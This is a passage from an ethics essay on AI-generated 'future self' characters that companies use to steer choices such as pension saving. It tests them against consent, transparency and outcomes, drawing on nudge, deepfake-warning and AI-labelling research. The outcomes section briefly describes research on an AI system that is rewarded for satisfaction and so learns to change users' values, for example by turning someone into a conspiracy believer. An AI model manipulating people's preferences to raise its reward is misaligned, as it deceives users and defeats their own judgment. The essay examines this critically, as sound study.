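These questions wouldn't make the regretful script legitimate unless Ana also knew that it exaggerates what saving can do. Tom can ask his character to exaggerate because he will know that it is exaggerating. But Ana would agree to the story expecting its account of how saving affects her life to be true.

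A customer who declines to use a simulated future self must be no worse off for refusing. She would pay the same fees, receive the same employer contribution and need the same number of taps to change how much she saves. The app would ask once and not bring it up again unless she did. A choice that is formally free may not be free in practice. Reijula and Hertwig cite Hungary, where 99.97 per cent of people counted as organ donors by default because they hadn't registered otherwise. If almost every customer accepts the simulation, the provider should check that declining is as easy as it looks.

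Ana should be able to delete the character's face, voice and life story with one press, whatever data protection law requires. Getting her money back is harder. British savers generally can't draw on a pension before 55, rising to 57 in 2028, so she could stop the extra payments but not recover those she had already made. Her consent therefore has to be sound before the first payment. Schelling mentions that legislatures guard against haste by reading a bill twice, and the provider could do something similar. A week after Ana presses the button to raise her contributions, it would ask her in an ordinary message, with no face or voice, whether she still wants to pay 8 per cent. If she didn't answer, she would stay at 5 per cent.

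Some customers who want to save will forget to reply. Each month's delay would cost Ana one extra payment and its growth, so one or two plain reminders would be reasonable.

The provider should also ask for consent again every year and whenever it gives the character a new aim. Agreeing to hear from an older self who encourages saving doesn't cover one who recommends the company's most expensive fund. If Ana ignores the yearly question, the provider should delete the character but leave her contribution unchanged, because she confirmed it separately.

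## Transparency as the test of legitimate influence

Each question in the consent rule began with a disclosure because the provider can't ask Ana to agree to something without telling her about it. The transparency test makes openness itself the standard. Under this test, the influence is legitimate if the sponsor exerts it openly and it would survive a full explanation.

An influence on Ana could pass the transparency test because it still works once she understands it, or because the provider can still justify it to her. Experiments have mostly measured whether disclosed influence still works, but the philosophical idea behind the test is about justification.

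### The publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person acting couldn't make its principle public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls similarly required principles that people could accept while everyone knew those principles governed their society. This rules out arrangements that work only as long as citizens misunderstand them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied the idea to nudges in *Nudge* (2008). Under their publicity principle, a government shouldn't adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens, and they apply the same rule to companies.

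This test requires more than openness. The father who makes his daughter feel guilty about New York hides nothing, but he would have trouble defending his method to her. Ana's provider would have similar trouble telling its customers that it had made a simulated woman blame her bad hip on her pension contributions.

In another respect the principle requires less than openness, because the provider must be able to defend the script but may never have to. A manager who believes in saving could sincerely expect customers to approve of it. Thaler and Sunstein also saw that a public announcement isn't always enough. They object even to a hypothetical government that openly uses subliminal messages against problems such as heavy drinking, because nobody can notice such a message when it arrives.

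*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports that a House of Lords committee in 2011 thought direct disclosure of a nudge was ethically best but would accept a nudge that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller disclosure might weaken the effect. That standard works for a canteen that puts the fruit at the front, where customers can see the arrangement. But Ana can't work out the provider's instructions by looking at the character, however perceptive she is, so the provider would have to tell her.

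### What there is to disclose

The provider could tell Ana any of these facts without telling her the others:

- AI generated the character, including its voice.
- The character's life is one imagined future among many.
- Certain assumptions and omissions shaped that future. The provider told the model to express regret, for example, and left out an older Ana who saved 5 per cent and was content.
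- The provider gains if she saves more.

Ana knows that AI made the character, but she doesn't know that the provider scripted its regret, and she would have to look up the fee. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) argues that a disclosure meant to counter manipulation should reveal at least that someone is trying to influence the choice, and in which direction. A notice could explain at length that the character is artificial and the future uncertain without revealing the attempt to influence her or its direction.

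### Nudges that people know about

Most research on disclosure concerns defaults, the options that take effect unless people choose something else. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms stating what treatment people would want if they were dying and couldn't speak for themselves. The participants were American university alumni and newspaper readers, aged about 50 on average. (The article gives their number as both 758 and 1,027.) The forms had answers already ticked for five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, and these answers favoured either prolonging life or comfort.

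| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort on a form favouring comfort | Chose comfort on a form favouring longer life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not until they had chosen | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| Before they chose | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| After their first choice, before choosing again on a form with no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Advance notice seems to have removed about two-fifths of the effect. The defaults made no clear difference on a separate question about people's overall goal for their care, since more than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they had. People with firm views were apparently hard to sway, with or without a disclosure.

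The notice also explained that other participants had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to treat the ticked boxes as advice. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that this makes their test conservative. It also makes the result more worrying, because people's answers about their own deaths still depended partly on which form they got.

Later research has mostly found that disclosure weakens nudges even less. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour more than undisclosed ones, but the advantage disappeared when they included only studies that also had a group with no nudge. About 88 per cent of the results concerned defaults, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory. In one of the laboratory experiments, led by Bruns in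 2018, the default was to give €8 of a €10 fee to reduce carbon emissions. Telling participants about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.

Michaelsen's review reaches a similar conclusion but gives reasons for caution. In several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure they had just seen. In two others, about a third of participants noticed unprompted that an option was preselected, and pointing it out raised the figure only to almost 60 per cent. Many of these nudges may therefore have kept working because people didn't take in the disclosure. Researchers also often used the default to get people to answer extra survey questions without pay, and participants who depended on the same researchers to approve their work may have read the disclosure as an instruction.

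### Arguments and testimony

AI labels have been similarly weak, at least on political arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and showed the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 0.1 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. About 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it, so doubt can't explain its weak effect.

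The label may have made so little difference because it was almost irrelevant to these messages, which relied on evidence and logic. An argument for paying athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label would do more to weaken messages that sound personal and human.

The source matters much more for testimony, because a confession that nobody made is no evidence of guilt. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, to test whether people disregard a confession that they know is fake. In the first two, a local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer appeared to admit eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video of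 something that never happened.

In the second experiment, people rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 for those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 for those who saw the specific warning, and −0.29 for a comparison group whose video had noise over the confession. The warning therefore removed about 60 per cent of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, roughly half the people who accepted that the video was fake still cited its contents as a reason to think the person guilty.

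The official and the influencer were both fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as true within the story. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, which complicates the result.

A larger study from August 2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues), found much the same. Its two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom, used a deepfake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the accusation's effect but didn't remove it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Even when people heard about the convictions and saw the warning, the accusation had about half the effect it had with the respected doctor and no warning.

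Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves a gap in people's understanding of the crash, and with no other culprit to fill it, they go back to the one they heard about. Feelings may also outlast belief for a while. In a study PsyPost reported on in May 2026, fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feelings had mostly faded by the end of the week.

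### What carries over to an AI future self

None of these experiments included an AI future self. Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't vary what they disclosed about their characters. In the trust game, nobody told participants that the voice was a copy of their own.

The deepfake results are probably the closest guide, because the regretful simulated Ana also gives testimony about things that never happened. If those results carry over, a clear warning would weaken the simulation's influence on the real Ana without ending it. She may find the story even harder to dismiss than a fake confession, since parts of it could still come true. She also has no other picture of herself at 67, so the invented one would fill a gap like the one Spearing and colleagues describe.

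The result on AI labels applies better to what the character says about growth rates and contributions. If those figures are right, Ana has little reason to discount them because they came from a machine. A vague warning could even make her too suspicious. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered ratings of guilt without making people any more likely to think the video they saw was fake. The results on defaults are the hardest to apply, because defaults work partly by reducing effort, and Ana has to press a button to save more money.

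Disclosing who gains can also make advice more biased. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When the estimators knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A provider that has disclosed its fee might likewise feel freer to write a pushy script.

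### Two readings of the same result

Suppose Ana reads a full disclosure, talks to the character and raises her contribution anyway. A defender could argue that the influence was acceptable because it never depended on concealment, while a critic could argue that the disclosure failed to protect her. Nearly all the evidence so far shows that influence persists after disclosure, which is consistent with both arguments.

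Each reading seems right for some cases. People who found a good argument for paying athletes still had that argument after they learned who wrote it, but those who relied on a confession they knew was fake had no comparable reason.

To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to vary the quality of the advice as well as the disclosure. Some savers would meet a character who recommends a contribution that suits their goals, and others one who recommends the overpriced fund. Half of each group would first read a full disclosure, including the fund's fees, and answer questions to show they understood it. Comparison groups would get the same facts in plain text, with no character. The percentages below are invented to show how the results might look.

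| Share who follow the advice | Plain text with the same facts | Character, no disclosure | Character with disclosure, if it protects people | Character with disclosure, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable contribution | 25% | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Overpriced fund | 5% | 30% | 8% | 28% |

The two readings predict the same result for the suitable contribution but different results for the fund, so an experiment that tests only good advice can't distinguish between them. If people who understand the disclosure stop following the bad advice but still follow the good, they are using what they learned. If they follow both about as often as before, the disclosure has informed them but not protected them.

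The groups would need to be much larger than those in the life-path experiment. With about 290 people per group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent. They should use small experimental accounts and reimburse any losses, since nobody should pay real pension fees for years to answer the question.

### Four principles from the life-path experiment

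Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles for protecting users' autonomy. One is to present several futures by default, and to tell users when they will see only one. The deepfake research gives this some indirect support, because a second future would give Ana something to replace the one she doubts. But several futures can still mislead. Two cheerful ones don't show how likely either is, and a choice between saving 5 and 8 per cent leaves out the option of paying off a credit card.

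Another option is to frame the character as a simulation, using visual cues, periodic reminders and wording such as "This is one possible future, not a prediction". That wording would be just as true of the regretful script, so Ana can't learn from it how the provider slanted the story.

They also want users to be able to contest the character by flagging mistakes, asking for a new version or editing the story. This would work well for claims about the past, such as a false memory that Ana had already decided to save more. She can't mark the bad hip as a mistake, because nobody knows what her hip will be like. But if she deletes it and the character regrets saving 5 per cent just as much, she may realise that the hip had nothing to do with her pension. That could teach her more than a notice would. Editing the story might also make her trust the rest of it more, since she helped to write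 it, and researchers would need to test which effect is stronger.

The remaining principle is to support users' own agency by presenting characters as partners in reflection rather than advisers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues base it on the non-significant link between initial agency and switching. The aim is sensible regardless of that result, but a provider could call its character a "partner" without changing the script. A stricter version would forbid the character from recommending an option and keep the contribution button off the same screen as the character.

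None of the four principles requires a sponsor to reveal that it gains from the user's choice, so a pension provider could follow all four without mentioning its fee. This is surprising because the same paper warns about a careers service that favours its partner employers.

### Two notices for Ana

Before the regretful session, the provider might show Ana this notice:

> Your Future Self is AI-generated and for illustration only. It shows one possible future based on your information, and is not a prediction, a guarantee or financial advice. Actual outcomes will vary. We may receive fees connected to your plan. Tapping Continue confirms that you have read this.

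Every sentence in the notice is true, and the notice would satisfy a rule requiring the provider to label AI, mention uncertainty and acknowledge fees. But Ana would still think that her answers had produced the woman's regrets. The word "may" also makes a fee that is certain sound like a remote possibility.

A notice that informed her would be more like this:

> We told this character to play you at 67 and to regret saving 5%. You can also meet a 67-year-old who saved 5% and is content. We made up the rented flat, the bad hip and the life alone. Saving 8% might help you pay for some things, but it wouldn't prevent all of this. With average growth, you would have about £99,000 at 67 if you save 5%, or £159,000 if you save 8%. Both figures are in today's money and could turn out much lower or higher. The extra saving costs you £75 a month now, and you normally can't take it out before you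 are 57. If you choose 8%, we will earn about £4,700 more in fees by the time you are 67.

The last figure applies the hypothetical 0.5 per cent fee to Ana's extra savings in each of the 37 years, assuming growth of 3 per cent.

This notice is longer, and many customers will skip it. The provider could check whether customers understand it by asking one question before the conversation starts: "Who decided that your older self would regret saving 5 per cent?" Ana could choose between "my answers", "the AI's forecast" and "the pension company". If half the customers chose wrongly, the notice would have failed to inform them, even if it was accurate.

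A customer who did understand the notice might wonder why the provider was showing her the regretful woman at all. The provider would probably wonder too, and might drop the script before it had to publish the notice. This may be the strongest argument for disclosure, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully. Food labels have worked partly by leading manufacturers to change their recipes, so that even shoppers who never read a label ate less trans fat. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues reported in a 2019 meta-analysis that labelling was associated with a fall of about 64 per cent in the artificial trans fat in products.

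## Outcomes as the test of legitimate influence

Under the outcomes test, an influence is legitimate if it leaves the person better off, however it worked. Food labels that help even the shoppers who never read them would pass. If Ana would otherwise be poor at 67, extra savings will pay her rent, but the careful notice she read at 30 won't.

The test is hard to apply because people disagree about what makes a life go better, and a persuasive session may change Ana's own opinion about that.

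### Three standards of "better off"

An outside standard uses a measure that someone other than Ana chose, such as retirement income, debt or years of good health. Regulators can check it, and Ana's mood doesn't affect it. The session does well by this standard, because with average growth she would have £159,000 at 67 instead of £99,000. But a pension balance doesn't reflect the year abroad she gave up. The choice of measure largely determines the result, and a pension provider will naturally choose the size of the pension.

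Thaler and Sunstein wanted to avoid this, so their stated aim in *Nudge* was to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) divides the cases into three groups. In the first, people know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. In the second, they lack self-control and the nudge helps them overcome that. In the third, they would be content with whichever outcome they were steered to, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it. Ana's case seems to belong to the second group, unless the session produced her preference, which would put it in the third.

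The economist Robert Sugden doubts that "better off, as judged by themselves" has one clear meaning. In his paper *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the phrase, and that sticking to either would have made the book less persuasive. *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes the example of Thomas, a patient who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. If Thomas's later preferences count, any nudge that changes his decision makes him better off as judged by himself. If his underlying preferences count instead, there may be none to find. Sugden thinks psychology doesn't support the idea that people have them.

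The third standard is later endorsement or regret. The provider could ask Ana in a year, or at 67, whether she is glad she raised her contribution. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) explains why her answer is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose you are choosing between a spy thriller and a romance, and you know that either will absorb you so much that you'll be glad you read it. Your future gladness then gives you no reason to choose one over the other. If you prefer the romance now, that is a reason to choose it, but a survey of satisfied readers wouldn't detect that preference.

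### Ana's values before and after

Suppose Ana gives each choice two ratings out of 10, one for her life up to 67 and one for her life afterwards. Before the session, she gives the earlier years 60 per cent of the weight and the later years 40 per cent. After it, she gives the earlier years 20 per cent and the later years 80 per cent.

| | Life up to 67 | Life after 67 | Score by her values before | Score by her values after |
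|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 5% | 8 | 4 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 |
| Move to 8% | 5 | 7 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6 |

If Ana never meets the character, she stays at 5 per cent and is content, because 6.4 is higher than 5.8. If she does meet it, she moves to 8 per cent and is content, because 6.6 is higher than 4.8. The provider could truthfully advertise that its customers are happy with their decision, but they would have been happy without the session too.

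The outcome is worse if Ana's new values fade within months, as closeness to the future self largely did among the Dutch students. She will then be paying 8 per cent but judging it by her old values. She scores her situation at 5.8, lower than if she had never opened the app, and she can't take the money out.

The numbers don't show whether the session improved Ana's values or corrupted them. If she had spent those hours with a good therapist and come away caring more about her health at 67, the table could look the same, and most people would trust the later values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) makes the same point about its own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make an objectionable influence look welcome.

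### Which values should count

One answer is to trust the values Ana had before anyone tried to change them. Derek Parfit's best-known case for this involves a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He signs a document giving them away that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should still refuse, because the older man is too unlike the younger one to release her from a promise she made to the younger. By the same reasoning, a later, grateful Ana can't excuse the provider for how it treated the Ana who opened the app.

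But people's earlier values can serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though he would dislike the life. An AI assistant that served only his original values would push him into poetry and keep him there. Parfit's view of weaker ties also supports protecting the older self. If Ana at 67 is in some ways like another person, then ruining her old age is like harming someone else, and in *Reasons and Persons* he concluded that great imprudence is morally wrong. Each Ana then has a claim against the other, with no common measure for weighing the two, and the provider has an argument for paternalism.

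The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always make the comparison. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but you can't know what it is like until you try it, and becoming vampires may have changed what they want. Paul thinks that having a child or joining the army can be similar. Saving another 3 per cent is hardly that kind of decision, but some of the decisions people bring to the life-path system are. For those, an AI future self is less useful than the vampire friends, who have at least lived the life they recommend.

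Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life and the new you would be like. This accounts for the limits of what people can know, but it gives researchers nothing to score. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the criterion gives no single answer when people might be happy either way. They think a direct measure of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. Using that measure would bring back the outside standard and the question of who chooses it.

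Pettigrew, who spent over a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, proposes counting all the selves at once. The person making the decision takes a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves would think of each option. To apply this to Ana, let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to her values after the session. Without the session she scores 6.4 throughout, so the session is an improvement only if:

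(1 − *w*) × 5.8 + *w* × 6.6 > 6.4

This holds only when *w*, the weight on her new values, is more than 0.75. Pettigrew wouldn't normally give them that much. He argues that it is often reasonable to give a self less weight the further its values are from one's present ones. Otherwise, people living under an oppressive government could do best by learning to like it, even when they might have changed it.

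Pettigrew applies this to a man named Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his future payments to charity. Fernando wants to accept now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should accept. However strongly the retired Fernando disagrees, his disagreement also makes him less like the man deciding, so his preferences count for less.

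This approach handles large changes well, but it requires numbers that nobody can observe and a way to compare satisfaction between different selves. It also measures how far values have moved, regardless of who moved them. A provider that shifted Ana's values slightly every year would always be relying on the approval of a self quite close to her present one.

Carroll and colleagues start with the influencer's incentives. They model a person's values as something an AI system's actions can change, then ask what the system will do if it is rewarded for satisfying those values. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But seeing it makes him a believer, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that and is ahead by the third. An app that learns from customers' satisfaction ratings could similarly be rewarded for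 changing what satisfies them.

They compare eight ways of deciding whose values the system should serve, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The cautious rule they propose allows an influence only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person might come to hold. Ana's session fails because 5.8 is worse than 6.4 according to her earlier values. Moving her to an identical fund with lower fees would pass.

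This rule often permits only inaction, and it would rule out many good teachers and therapists. It is too strict for a therapist whose patient has asked for help changing. But it seems about right for a company that profits from changing its users' priorities, since Ana loses little if her provider leaves hers alone.

### Who might end up worse off

Even if everyone agreed on a standard, someone would still have to measure the results. No one who met an AI future self at 30 has yet reached 67, so nobody has measured the outcome that Ana's provider promises. Short-term effects are easier to study, and some could be harmful.

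Extra saving helps only people who can spare the money. Suppose Ana owes £900 on a credit card at 22 per cent interest and makes £900 in extra contributions over a year. Those contributions might grow by £45 over the following year, while the unpaid card would cost her £198 in interest. The Mexican trial didn't record whether clients went into debt to make their deposits.

Automatic enrolment, which puts employees into a pension unless they opt out, offers a partial guide. John Beshears and colleagues studied its introduction at small British employers in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (2024). Each extra month of enrolment raised the average employee's pension savings by £32 to £38 and their unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans, by £7. Loan defaults fell slightly, so most people seem to have coped. But automatic enrolment doesn't rely on fear. An emotional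 appeal from a simulated future self might work best on anxious people with little money to spare, and an average could hide its effect on them.

There is clearer evidence that an aged face can upset people. In *UK women smokers' experiences of an age-progression smoking cessation intervention* (2022), Walker, Grogan and colleagues showed 15 women their own faces ageing to 72, with and without the effects of smoking. The women described shock, anxiety and fear. One, whom the researchers call Mary, thought she looked like a witch. In a later group discussion, she said the picture had stuck with her for a while and that she took it more seriously because it was her own face. Seeing her own face may have made the picture both upsetting and useful.

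The same team then tested whether reducing the shock of seeing the aged pictures would weaken their effect (Walker, Grogan and colleagues, 2024, *An Age-Progression Intervention for Smoking Cessation*). They randomly assigned 72 women to see the pictures with neutral instructions, to see them with reassuring phrases such as "do not be alarmed", or to do a spot-the-difference puzzle. About 58 per cent of the women who saw the pictures tried to quit within a month, compared with 15 per cent of the puzzle group. That difference was no longer significant at three months, and the number of cigarettes smoked never differed significantly between the groups.

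The researchers had expected reassurance to weaken intentions to quit, but after three months only the reassured women had significantly stronger intentions than the puzzle group. With 22 to 27 women per group, this result doesn't prove that shock is unnecessary, but it leaves sponsors little justification for assuming they have to frighten people.

In both studies, researchers asked women who expected to find the topic distressing not to take part. In the Australian pharmacy trial, Burford and colleagues screened smokers for body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people become preoccupied with flaws in their appearance, and found no cases. These precautions were sensible, but they mean we can learn little from the results about the people most likely to be hurt. An app that anyone can download may not screen its users this way.

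The school trials leave a similar gap. In the Brazilian sunscreen trial, 17 per cent of pupils in the classes that used the app had dropped out after six months, compared with 6 per cent in the other classes. *Effect of a Face-Aging Mobile App–Based Intervention on Skin Cancer Protection Behavior* reports no sign that the missing pupils had different sun habits, but some may still have left because they hated the picture. In *A Medical Student-Delivered Smoking Prevention Program, Education Against Tobacco, for Secondary Schools*, Brinker, Owczarek and colleagues (2017) used aged faces with German pupils aged 11 to 15 and reported no adverse events. School staff were on hand for health problems during the visits, but the questionnaires covered smoking, not how pupils felt about their appearance afterwards.

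A simulated future self could help or harm people with depression. Many of them find it hard to imagine good things happening to them in detail. A cheerful older self might supply some of that detail or might seem like someone else, and a lonely one could confirm what they already fear. Average results can't show which of these happens. In the first Future You trial, anxiety fell by an average of 0.68 points among people who talked with the chatbot. The average would also fall by about that much if 95 people in 100 improved by one point and the other five got worse by five: (95 × 1 − 5 × 5) / 100 = 0.70.

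Attachment would take longer to appear, and the experiments that measured how AI future selves affect mood or choices ended within about a week. In a four-week study of 981 ChatGPT users, Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavier use caused the loneliness or dependence. But a character that has the user's face and memories and asks about her plans every evening could be harder to give up than a general assistant.

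### When fear backfires

The regretful session is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change behaviour by showing people something bad that could happen to them. Psychologists have long argued over whether such messages work. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The appeals worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and when they recommended a single action instead of a repeated one.

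A 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was more cautious. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it. Threats changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Those who don't feel able may protect themselves in other ways, such as by deciding that the message is exaggerated or avoiding the subject.

Fear works best when people can easily act on it, as Ana can by pressing one button in her app. A customer who can't afford another £75 a month feels the same fear but can't do anything useful about it, and may stop opening messages about pensions. Trials that count only contributions would record "no change" both for this customer and for one who is content to stay at 5 per cent.

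Ageing images have had mixed results in schools, where the repeated habits are harder to change. Brinker and colleagues note that school programmes in which doctors rely on frightening statements haven't reduced smoking in the long term. They tried a more positive approach in their own trial. Over a year, smoking rose from 3.1 to 7.2 per cent in the ordinary classes and from 3.0 to 5.8 per cent in the classes that saw aged faces, but the difference wasn't significant. The team also lost track of more than half the 1,504 pupils, largely because a change to the identification codes stopped it from matching their questionnaires.

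The Brazilian pupils did better. The share who had checked their own skin for signs of cancer in the past six months rose from 25 to 49 per cent in classes that used the app and barely changed in the others. But the gain in sunscreen use was significant only among girls.

Real images of damage seem to help a little too. *Visualising health risks with medical imaging for changing recipients' health behaviours* pooled studies of 4,308 people, and most of the studies used scans of the heart or arteries. People who saw their own images were about 11 per cent more likely to be non-smokers afterwards, which would raise a non-smoking rate of 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

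A simulated aged face is partly guesswork, unlike a scan, which shows existing damage. According to *Photoaging Mobile Apps as a Novel Opportunity for Melanoma Prevention*, the makers of the Sunface app had no 25-year trials and had to extrapolate from what researchers knew about skin damage.

### Deception that works

Suppose the provider tells Ana, falsely, that the state pension will disappear before she retires. She moves to 8 per cent and never learns the truth. At 67 she is better off by every standard above, so the lie seems to pass the outcomes test.

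Defenders of the test can reply that it should judge rules, not single acts. A rule that lets sponsors deceive customers for the customers' own good would apply to every sponsor that believed, or claimed to believe, that its customers would benefit. Suppose a deception gains a customer £200 when the sponsor judges her interests correctly and costs her £600 when it doesn't. The rule then does more good than harm only if sponsors are right more than three times in four, since 0.75 × £200 equals 0.25 × £600. Sponsors that earn a fee either way are unlikely to be that reliable. In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok argued that liars tend to overrate the good their lies will do and underrate the harm. Widespread deception would also teach customers to ignore honest warnings.

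The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that following a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good was "rule worship". His objection has some force in emergencies but less in Ana's case, because her provider would have to be sure about the next 37 years of her life and has a financial incentive to feel sure.

Counting results across all sponsors explains why a ban on deception is wise, but because Ana gained, it doesn't explain why the provider wronged her in particular. If sponsors became right nine times in ten, the same calculation would permit the lie, and many people would still think Ana had a complaint.

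### What a fair trial would measure

A trial of Ana's app would need a comparison group that got the same figures in plain text. Researchers independent of the provider would then follow both groups, including those who stopped using the app.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the session | How much she wants to save, how she weighs the present against the future, her debts, and her mood |
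| A month later | The same questions, with no character on the screen, and whether she would make the same choice again after a full explanation of the script and the fee |
| After a year | Contributions, new debts, missed bills, how often she talks to the character, and how she feels when she has to stop |
| After five years, then from pension records | Whether she kept up the payments, what she gave up for them, and whether she regrets it |

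The researchers should score each result by both the values people had at the start and the values they have now. If the two scores differ, they should report both instead of averaging them or keeping the more flattering one. They should also publish how many people got worse, not only the average change, and ask everyone who dropped out why. People with depression or body-image problems need a separate, smaller study, with clinicians involved, before a provider offers them the app.

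Detecting rare harms requires large samples. If none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A group of 38, like those in the life-path experiment, could therefore show no serious distress even if the true rate were nearly 8 per cent. With 3,000 people, the upper limit falls to 0.1 per cent, which would still be 2,200 people in an app with 2.2 million users.

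## Five cases, three tests and the law

A fair trial of Ana's app would take at least five years, but sponsors and regulators have to decide sooner. They also have to judge simulations that have nothing to do with pensions. Most of the details in these five cases are invented.

- Ana's pension provider shows her the regretful session after the vague notice, which is accurate but doesn't mention the script.
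- A health insurer takes £12 a month off the premium of customers who talk every week to an older self who urges them to exercise. The app explains the arrangement in full.
- A careers service is free because employers pay it, which it doesn't tell its users. They meet vivid future selves who work for those employers and duller ones who work elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues raised a case like this as a danger of systems such as theirs.
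- A probation service invites men to the virtual reality session from the Dutch offender study.
- A cosmetic clinic advertises on a social network. Software takes the viewer's profile picture, ages it by 20 years and puts it beside a smoother "after treatment" version, with a price and the label "AI-generated advertisement".

| Case | Consent | Transparency | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension app | Fails: Ana agreed to a simulation, not a slanted one | Fails: the notice leaves out the script | Probably passes on income at 67, unclear by her own values |
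| Insurer's app | Doubtful: refusing costs £144 a year | Passes | Good for people who start exercising, bad for those who can't |
| Careers service | Fails: users wanted guidance and got recruitment | Fails: nobody mentions the payments | Seems to pass, because most users like their jobs |
| Offender sessions | Doubtful: a refusal might count against the man | Passes if he knows who will see his answers | Unknown |
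| Clinic's advertisement | Fails: nobody asked before using the viewer's face | Passes | Good for most patients, bad for some people who only saw it |

### Where the tests disagree

The insurer passes the transparency test because it hides nothing. It fails the consent test, although a discount isn't always pressure, and people happily accept discounts for fitting burglar alarms. Much depends on what customers paid before. If the insurer raised every premium by £12 on the day it launched the app, customers who refuse are paying a penalty, whatever the insurer calls it. Under the outcomes test, the problem is different. A customer with severe arthritis has to sit through a weekly lecture about running or pay more. The insurer could solve both problems by offering the same discount for something else, such as a yearly check-up.

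In the careers service case, only the outcomes test misses the wrong. Suppose a student who would have become a nurse goes into insurance sales instead and rates her life at 7 out of 10. She would have rated it 8 as a nurse, but she never finds that out, and a survey would count her as satisfied. A trial could compare steered users with unsteered ones, but it would have to be large. If steering lowered the average rating by 0.1 points, and ratings typically varied by 2 points from person to person, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. All three tests cover only harm to the user, so they also miss the harm to a hospital that can't afford simulated nurses and loses applicants to firms that can afford simulations.

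The clinic's label is honest, but the viewer sees it at the same moment as her aged face, so it can't protect her from the shock. Patient surveys won't reveal the problem either, because they leave out people who saw the advertisement but didn't have the treatment. Suppose 100,000 people see the advertisement, 200 have the treatment, and 190 of those are pleased. The clinic can advertise 95 per cent satisfaction even if the picture upset 2 per cent of everyone else, which is about 2,000 people, or ten times the number of patients. Consent is the useful test here, and a button reading "See your face at 60" would largely meet it.

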